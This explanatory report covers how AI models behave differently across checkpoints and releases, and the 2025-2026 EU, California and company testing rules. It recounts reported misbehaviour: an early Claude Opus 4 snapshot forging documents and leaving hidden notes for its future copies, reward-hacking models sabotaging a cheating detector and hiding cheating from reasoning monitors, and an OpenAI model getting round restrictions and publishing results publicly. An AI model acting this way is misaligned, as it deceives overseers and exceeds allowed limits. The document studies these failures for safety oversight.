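Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes tests of an early snapshot by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed and deceived more than any other leading model it had studied. In scenarios that gave it a goal in conflict with its developers' wishes, the snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but still advised against releasing that version, even for use inside Anthropic.

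Anthropic had found similar faults in its own tests. Early snapshots were far too willing to obey harmful standing instructions, to the point of helping to plan terrorist attacks. The company traced this partly to a set of fine-tuning examples that it had left out by accident. After further training, the final model resisted such instructions much better and deceived less in Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic released it under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. (The stricter level was a precaution about help with weapons, not a response to Apollo's findings.)

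A reader who applied Apollo's verdict to the released model would have been too pessimistic, while readers of the o1 card risked being too optimistic. Both mistakes come from assuming that a result for one version of a model applies to every version with the same name. The version Apollo tested had the same pretraining as the released one, but later fine-tuning changed the behaviour a great deal.

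The evidence for the improvement is also less independent than the evidence for the fault. Apollo found the fault in an early snapshot, but Anthropic relied on its own tests of later snapshots to judge the final model. Because Anthropic had every reason to want the problem solved, a repeat of Apollo's tests on the final model would have been more convincing. Still, the episode is a good argument for letting outsiders test unfinished models. Apollo caught a serious fault while there was time to correct it, and the public learned of it because Anthropic chose to publish an embarrassing result.

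### Misbehaviour that begins during training

Anthropic learned what had gone wrong with Opus 4 only afterward. In November 2025, its researchers worked with Redwood Research to produce a fault deliberately and follow it through training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, or getting a high score by fooling the grader without doing the task. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through extra training on documents written to describe them. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models.

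The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with fictional criminals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on their project's code, which included a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 per cent of attempts. These behaviours rose sharply when the model learned to cheat, so a tester who examined a checkpoint from shortly before then would have found a model that behaved normally.

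The researchers then gave the model standard safety training based on conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A company that tested only the finished model, and only with chat questions, would have passed it. The same questions would have exposed the problem in a checkpoint from before the safety training. The earlier version was more informative than the release version because the later training hid the misbehavior in the kinds of tests people usually run.

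More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating. It also helped to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. This fits the finding of Betley and colleagues that training a model on insecure code caused little misbehavior elsewhere when the user in the training examples had asked for such code.

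The experiment made cheating much more likely than it would be in ordinary training, and other researchers have only partly reproduced the result. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Black and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, including gpt-oss, and public coding tasks. Their models learned to cheat consistently, but the wider misbehaviour was severe in some tests and rare or absent in others. Whether training causes this wider misbehaviour seems to depend on details nobody can yet list, so a company can't assume its next model will be free of it because its last one was.

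Black and colleagues also tried a common technique that penalises a model for drifting too far from its starting point. Models trained with the penalty still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning made it look as if they were solving the problem. They showed less of the wider misbehaviour than models trained without the penalty, so they would have looked better on the usual tests. Anyone who relied on their reasoning to catch cheating would have missed it.

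### Reasoning that testers can no longer trust

Many tests of behaviour depend on reading this written reasoning, which sometimes shows that a model intends to cheat or has noticed that it is being tested. This works only if the reasoning is an accurate record of the model's thinking, and training between versions can make it less accurate.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The run was "not part of any production model". As it progressed, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without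 mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the features of the solutions track actual cheating, a rough estimate from these figures is that for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but used far fewer of the telltale words. A tester who compared two checkpoints by searching for those words would have reported a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more.

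In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked at the question stage by stage at OpenAI. They measured two abilities that make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and controlling what the reasoning shows. The first depended on pretraining. Base models that predicted text better could later do more without visible reasoning, and some changes of architecture had the same effect. Control over the reasoning could increase later,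 through reinforcement learning and training on text that other models had written. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both measures are imperfect proxies, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Other results on the later stages of training are mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that in two families of open models, the models' control over their reasoning fell quickly with more post-training, although larger models had somewhat more control. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that the early part of reinforcement learning can make reasoning easier to monitor, but only with suitably varied training data. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the answer. This stage largely repaired models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative.

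A company that finds a checkpoint's reasoning honest in May has little basis for assuming the same of a July version. It can better forecast how well a model will reason without writing its reasoning down, because the measurement that predicts this is available as soon as pretraining ends. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants every leading company to publish, as OpenAI has, how its base models' skill at predicting text relates to the length of task they can do without visible reasoning.

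A suitable test may also not exist when a model is released. Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its written reasoning than any other model measured by October 2026, according to Cheng, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it had not been created. Keeping old versions available would let testers run new tests on them.

### Forecasting behaviour from past conversations

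In June 2026 OpenAI presented Deployment Simulation, a method that addresses the failure of the GPT-4o update more directly. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses it on release candidates before anyone else sees them. OpenAI takes a real conversation between a user and the current model, removes everything after one of the user's messages, and has the candidate write the next reply. Automatic graders check the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and a separate audit looks for new kinds. After the release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model so that OpenAI can compare its forecast with the model's actual behaviour.

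Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and finalised the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had made one correction to the method after the model's release.

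The median error was a factor of 1.5, which would turn a true rate of 10 in 100,000 into a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. The largest for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

When a rate changed by at least half from one release to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, did so in 7 of 13. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model gave forecasts that were about as accurate overall as the simulation's. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average.

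That comparison is also evidence of how much behaviour carries over. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and nine by less. Assuming no change is therefore a reasonable guess for a typical category, but it can't warn of new problems, which is the main reason to test. The simulation could have warned of one, because when the researchers retrospectively applied the audit to GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the only new kind of misbehaviour they know of in that period's ChatGPT conversations.

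To find where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 continue conversations it had already had with real users, so that both the model and the conversations matched real use. The largest errors remained. They came from differences in the surrounding software, and with perfect imitation of that software the biggest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect a mismatch in how they generated replies, which they have since corrected. Testing the behaviour of the exact weights that the company will release is therefore not enough if the tools and settings around them differ.

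Developers also keep adjusting a model after release, so a test on release day may not reflect its later behaviour. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more during the months one model was in use than between that model and the next, though the largest shifts came with new models. Changes to the standing instructions may explain part of this variation.

Models often recognise tests and may behave better in them, whichever version is being tested. Using real conversations also helps with this problem. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and 99 to 100 per cent of conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it classifies a conversation as a test would have little chance to do so in the real or simulated ones.

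OpenAI has extended the method to its own staff's use of unreleased models. It took about 120,000 coding sessions that employees had run with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each. An untested model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so a second model simulated the tools' responses. This model had access to the original session, the code and a record of past responses, and it was accurate enough that a judge based on GPT-5.4 could not distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI learned that the model misbehaved more than its predecessor in most categories.

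OpenAI estimates that the method can't detect events rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and the catastrophes that safety frameworks cover may be at least that rare. Old conversations also don't show what people will do with a new ability. The ChatGPT study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The graders often rely on the model's written reasoning, so they would miss the kind of misbehaviour that Google's accident produced.

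Outsiders can use the same method, but less accurately. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. These forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64 per cent of the time, which is above chance but too low to base a decision on.

### Which results carried over

Knowledge seems to carry over best from the tested version to the released one. No release version in these cases turned out to have dangerous scientific knowledge that a late checkpoint lacked, which is to be expected because most knowledge comes from pretraining. But the evidence is thin, because companies rarely publish the same test for both versions. Anthropic came closest to doing so with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It tested six snapshots, found that some were stronger in biology and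 others in hacking or autonomy, and used the highest score from any of them. That is a sensible rule for a company that can't repeat every test, because it doesn't assume the last version is the most capable.

Skill at long tasks with tools carries over less reliably from the tested version to the released one. It depends on following instructions and formats, which late training tends to improve, as it did for o1. A company can allow for this with a wider safety buffer or simply rerun the automated agent tests.

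Behaviour often changed between versions. Claude Opus 4 became much safer between the snapshot and the release, GPT-4o became worse in a single update, and about half of the rates that OpenAI tracked changed noticeably from one GPT-5 model to the next. The honesty of a model's reasoning can also change, and it needs testing first because several of the other tests rely on it.

The slowest tests measure the capabilities that change least between versions. Experts may need weeks to judge how much a model could help with a biological weapon, and they can usually test a late checkpoint instead of the release version if its score is well below the threshold. Most tests of behaviour are automatic and can run on the release version in days. OpenAI divided its tests for o1 in roughly this way, which was defensible for everything except the agent tasks. OpenAI should have named the version beside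 each score from the start.

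## Laws and rewritten company policies, July 2025 to July 2026

Until the summer of 2025, a company that dropped a promise to test checkpoints or fine-tuned versions faced criticism but no legal penalty. Over the following year, the European Union and California began to regulate how companies test their most capable models. Both laws let companies write much of their own testing policy, so their effect depends heavily on what OpenAI, Anthropic and others then wrote.

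### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk". It presumes this risk if a model's training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn of a model while it is still in training.

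The Act also requires the company to evaluate the model, but it doesn't specify which versions to test or how often. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) filled in much of that detail in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must persuade the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission promised to treat signatories who fell short in the first year as acting in good faith. The grace period ended on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office enforces the duties. Companies have until August 2027 to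 comply for models already on sale before August 2025.

Under the Code, a company assesses risk throughout a model's life, partly by running "lighter-touch model evaluations" at trigger points, for which automated tests are enough. The company may define the trigger points by time, training computation, stage of development, the number of people with access, the computation spent on each answer, or new tools. It must justify its choice in the safety framework it sends to the AI Office. If a light test raises concerns, the company tests more widely or carries out a full assessment.

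This restores the promise to test during training, but without a fixed interval. Heron's maker could run the light tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, as Anthropic promised in 2023, or only at the end of pretraining and again before staff start using the model. Either might satisfy the AI Office. One advantage of the flexible rule over the old ones is that a company can also test when it gives a model a web browser or lets it reason for longer, since neither change is reflected in training compute. But outsiders may never learn the trigger points, because the company has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risks.

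Before a model goes on sale, the company must carry out a full assessment, in which it identifies the severe risks, tests for them, and decides whether they are acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the test and for abilities the testers failed to bring out, but the Code gives no figure for it. There was good reason not to set one, because Anthropic had admitted in its review of the first year of its policy that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer it had promised, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. The Code does require a company to explain its margin to the AI Office, which can then question it.

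The Code is stricter about how to test. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. The Code lists fine-tuning as one method but doesn't explicitly require worst-case fine-tuning. However, if a company's own risk scenarios include a gang that steals the weights and retrains the model, its testers must match what that gang could do. OpenAI's 2025 rule ties fine-tuning to the access OpenAI intends to give, so it doesn't require this for a model OpenAI plans to keep private.

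Testers must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. They must have enough time as well, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days (about four weeks) appropriate for most risks and methods. The Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's o3 had only days.

The glossary defines "model", which most company policies leave undefined. In a risk assessment, the word covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and any that many people use. Heron's maker therefore can't comply by testing only one weak version. Its report to the AI Office must describe each version on sale or in use and explain how test scores compare across them. If the Code had applied to o1 in December 2024, OpenAI would have had to give the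 AI Office the explanation that readers of the system card waited two weeks for, though the public might still not have seen it.

### Updates and cheaper copies

After release, a company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include further post-training, additional tools and more computation for each answer. If the company makes such a change on purpose, it must finish a new full assessment before releasing the changed model, though it can reuse earlier results that still apply.

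If the extra training in Heron's October update made the model much better at hacking, the company would have to complete the new assessment before releasing the update. But the company has to act only if it has grounds to think that something important changed, and the easiest way to find out is to run the light tests. A company that doesn't include updates among its trigger points could honestly say that it had no such grounds.

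The Code covers changes in a model's behavior as well as its capabilities, whereas OpenAI's 2025 exemption for derived versions depends only on capabilities. Even so, OpenAI might not have had to reassess GPT-4o under the Code after the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users. The Code concerns severe risks, such as large-scale manipulation, so OpenAI would have needed a new assessment only if the flattery weakened its case that those risks were acceptable.

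For its most capable models, a company must also send the AI Office an updated report every six months. It may skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed.

This last category is the Code's answer to derived versions such as Heron Mini. To place Heron Mini in it, the company must show three things for each risk:

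- It foresees no materially different way for the copy to cause harm.
- The copy scores no higher than the original on up-to-date, lightweight tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- It knows of no difference in behaviour, design or safeguards that would make the copy materially more dangerous.

The company then doesn't need independent outside testers, the six-monthly updates or the published summary for that model, but it still has to do its own assessment before release. This rule is better than OpenAI's 2025 exemption for derived versions because the company has to run tests to find out whether the copy has become more capable.

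The third condition is the weakest because it covers only differences the company knows about. Harmless customer-service training caused a loss of refusals in small models, and a test of ability would not reveal a similar loss. The company would also have to test the copy's refusals, which the condition doesn't clearly require.

The Code also limits how far small gains can add up. The company must compare Heron Mini with a model that has completed a full assessment, so it can't compare each update only with the barely tested one before it. As an exception, a model on sale before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the comparison without a full assessment, unless there are other grounds to doubt its safety. This exception matters less as those models fall further behind newer ones.

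### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

The Code applies to the company that provides a model. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, a business that modifies someone else's model, such as a hospital that fine-tunes Heron, also becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

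A business often doesn't know how much computation went into the original model. If it doesn't, the threshold for becoming a provider is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. A business that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

Very few modifications will reach the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a third of GPT-4's computing cost would be about $17 million, whereas Qi and colleagues needed less than $0.20 to undo most of a model's refusals. Every fine-tuning experiment described so far would probably fall below the threshold for a leading model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current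 modifications to reach it. The Commission can still judge cases individually, so a cheap change with dramatic effects might count, but the business making it would have little reason to expect that.

The Commission set the threshold high so that most developers could build on existing models without taking on a frontier company's duties. A hospital, for example, could hardly carry out a biological-weapons assessment. But computation is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. As a result, the original developer never sees the hospital's version, and these rules don't require the hospital to test it. The Code addresses this only indirectly, by requiring the original developer's safeguards to withstand deliberate attacks, including those that use fine-tuning.

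The rule for the original developer is simpler. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the company does to its own model after the main pretraining run starts is part of the same model's life cycle, including fine-tuning for a specialised purpose after release. Heron's maker therefore has duties from January, when pretraining starts, and can't escape them by renaming the October update. The drawback is that no amount of extra training automatically creates a new model, so a new assessment depends on whether the company decides that its old case for safety no longer holds.

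### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and relies much more on companies' own policies. It requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks, follow them, and make no misleading statements about whether they do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The frameworks must address catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

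The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. If Heron's pretraining took 8 × 10^25 operations and its post-training another 3 × 10^25, the law would cover Heron, although pretraining alone was below the threshold. Counting post-training matters now that companies use so much computation for reinforcement learning. The law would not cover a hospital that fine-tuned Heron, because the law applies only to developers who use that much computation themselves.

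A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include a summary of their risk assessments in the report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides. Heron's maker therefore wrote the test that determines whether Heron's October update needs a report.

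SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This resembles Anthropic's three-month rule of 2023, but the developer only has to report the assessments it has made, not run new tests each quarter. The law also sets no schedule for testing checkpoints and doesn't require worst-case fine-tuning.

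New York and Illinois have followed California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026.

### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI responded to the new laws by publishing a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It designates this document as its safety framework under California law and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law.

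The new framework covers a narrower range of models than the old one. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" to models that its staff use internally, when the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. The language about circumventing oversight closely follows SB 53. By contrast, the Preparedness Framework covers internal AI agents that are a substantial advance on earlier systems, regardless of which danger is at issue.

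OpenAI's promises about timing are also weaker in the new framework. It writes that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life and that it "may from time to time" run light tests. It gives two examples of when it might do so: when it releases an updated model, and when it has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. Both are sensible, but neither requires testing a checkpoint during training. Signatories of the EU Code commit to running such tests. OpenAI may have made firmer promises in the full framework it gives to the AI Office, but the public can't hold it to those.

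OpenAI commits to running automated tests before releasing any model the framework covers. It still treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound and adds unspecified safety margins. The framework doesn't mention worst-case fine-tuning or helpful-only versions.

OpenAI's wording on updates differs from the Code's. The Code lets a company skip a six-monthly report if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and available tools haven't changed. OpenAI will skip one if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". A version that had become more deceptive without becoming more capable would need a new report under the Code's rule but not under OpenAI's. OpenAI also promises to update a report after assessing a changed model, but doesn't repeat the Code's requirement to finish before the change goes on sale. A looser summary doesn't reduce a signatory's duties under the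 Code, but a reader who relied on it would misunderstand them.

OpenAI has no settled test for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in the Code. It considers its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model, but it means the public has no test result for manipulation when a model is released.

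### Anthropic's periodic reports

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the company's thresholds for automating AI research. It said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced its whole policy with the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. Its earlier policy had committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It therefore separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and declined to commit to the industry-wide measures unless other companies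 did too.

This argument concerns pauses and expensive safeguards. It has little bearing on testing, which costs far less than stopping work on a model. A company can test a checkpoint every three months even if no competitor does. But Anthropic also dropped its remaining testing rules when it rewrote the policy. The old triggers for a full assessment, a fourfold rise in effective compute and six months of accumulated improvements, now appear only in the policy's change log, as does the provision to account for thieves fine-tuning a stolen model.

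Anthropic replaced these rules with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In each report, it describes its released models, the evidence about their abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. This is more than OpenAI offers the public, and it makes Anthropic defend a conclusion instead of only listing test scores. Anthropic has to include evaluations of each model, but the policy doesn't specify when to run them, on which checkpoint, or with how much fine-tuning.

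The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, lets a Risk Report describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that cut-off might therefore not be covered by a Risk Report for about seven months. Anthropic must publish an analysis sooner in two cases. When it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model too. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose much greater risks of certain kinds, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

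Between versions 3.0 and 3.4, Anthropic narrowed the rule on internal models. The rule originally covered any internal model that might pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones, including risks from chemical and biological weapons. It now covers only the risk that a model sabotages human efforts and the risk from automated research. An internal checkpoint with exceptional skill in virology would no longer require a report for that reason alone. Anthropic may have made the change because few people can misuse a model that only staff can reach, but a thief could still take the weights. The change log doesn't mention the narrowing, though Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so a careful reader can probably find it.

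Anthropic also changed some of the thresholds it uses to judge test results. In February, a model crossed the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, the model had to be able to substitute for one of a few world-leading specialists, but the damage only had to be comparable to that of COVID-19. It is hard to say whether the new threshold is stricter. Even if the tests are identical, results from March and August are judged against different thresholds.

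Some of the new policy's checks on Anthropic are stronger than before. Anthropic must share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, say so if it removes material from the public copy, and commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. If a report on a model that can automate AI research leaves out important information, an outside expert must review the full text and publish an opinion.

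GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, welcomed the reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as a gain in transparency but pointed out that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A supporter of the rewrite argued in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been free to revise its commitments, though readers could easily have thought they were binding.

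The 2023 rules had one advantage over the new reports, which is that they set deadlines for tests, so an outsider could check whether a test was late. Anthropic reported that one test was three days late. The new reports set no deadlines, so outsiders can't make this check.

Google DeepMind had already replaced its fixed testing intervals with the word "regularly" in February 2025. Version 3 of its framework, published that September, extended safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models, such as advanced AI research. These reviews apply only once a model has reached a critical capability level, so they don't replace routine tests of checkpoints.

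The table shows what remains of three of the older promises in the rules and policies of 2025 and 2026.

| Document | Fixed testing interval | Worst-case fine-tuning | Test of checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, July 2025 | none; the company chooses and justifies trigger points | only if needed to match likely attackers | yes, with light tests at "appropriate trigger points" |
| California's SB 53, January 2026 | none; quarterly summaries on internal use | not required | not required |
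| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | none; reports "every 3-6 months" | not mentioned | none before internal use |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | none; light tests "from time to time" | not mentioned | optional |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still contains the company's narrower 2025 promises to fine-tune a model if it will release the weights and to test a checkpoint if forecasts suggest severe risk. OpenAI now presents a different document to California as its framework, which may affect whether anyone can enforce those promises. Similarly, Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles compliance with California's SB 53 in separate documents.

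### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 faced its first public test within weeks, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the model as the first to reach "High" in cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework required special safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without these safeguards.

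OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cybersecurity skill with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests and that the Safety Advisory Group had agreed.

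The Midas Project disputed both parts of this answer. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. It said OpenAI also could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was unambiguous.

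OpenAI's argument about the tests is the weaker half of its defence. Nolan reports that OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. A low score on a proxy doesn't rule out the ability itself. In its later framework, OpenAI says it had treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the rule.

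The argument about wording is harder for outsiders to settle, partly because SB 53 makes a company follow its framework but lets the company write it. If a company makes a material change, it has to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't have to show that the new text is as strict as the old. A company that foresees a problem can therefore change the rule first, and one that doesn't may still argue that critics misread an unclear rule. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

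California can impose penalties that may reach millions of dollars, but the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute still forced OpenAI to explain publicly which safeguards it had applied and why. It might not have done so if its promise had been purely voluntary.

Three months later, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its second level for cyberattacks covers models that automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, but OpenAI promises only "appropriate" measures at that level, not any particular safeguard against deception or sabotage. If OpenAI released a similar model under this framework, the Midas Project would have much less to base a complaint on, although OpenAI could still get into trouble for misleading statements about its safety practices.

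A company can't solve the same problem in Europe by rewriting its framework. It must send the AI Office the full text of any change within five business days, with a log explaining how and why the framework changed. The new version must still meet the Code's standard, and the Commission can then decide for itself whether the company has met its duties under the Act.

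## Incidents with unreleased models and new rules for training, July to December 2026

By the summer of 2026, most laws and company policies still treated a model's release as the main time to test it. Between July and December, incidents with unreleased models drew attention to the training run and to the period when only a company's staff can use a model.

### Failures that only long tasks revealed

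OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case, it was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it published them on a public website.

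A short test can easily miss a fault like this. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule in each hour of work. A one-hour test would reveal the fault once in a hundred runs, while a three-day task would have about an even chance of revealing it. The hourly rate may also rise during a long task. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions.

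OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. Improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is good evidence that the tests measured something that mattered. The tests can't show whether the model has other faults that nobody has seen yet.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added new safeguards and reran a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gave no counts, and the reruns did not always reproduce the original misbehaviour, so this was a modest check. In the several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

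Even if OpenAI had kept all the 2023 promises, it would probably not have caught this fault, because the promises concerned what a model could do and the fault lay in what this model did unasked. Deployment Simulation, the method OpenAI had presented a month earlier, does measure behaviour, but it replays old sessions, and few sessions with earlier models can have lasted as long as this model's. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so a company should start with limited, closely watched use. That is sensible, though it means some testing happens while the model is doing real work.

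In July, OpenAI also disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the incident as a reason for stronger standards. Most relevant to the testing promises, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had underestimated what the model involved could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have passed its own "Critical" level without noticing.

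### August: the first pause

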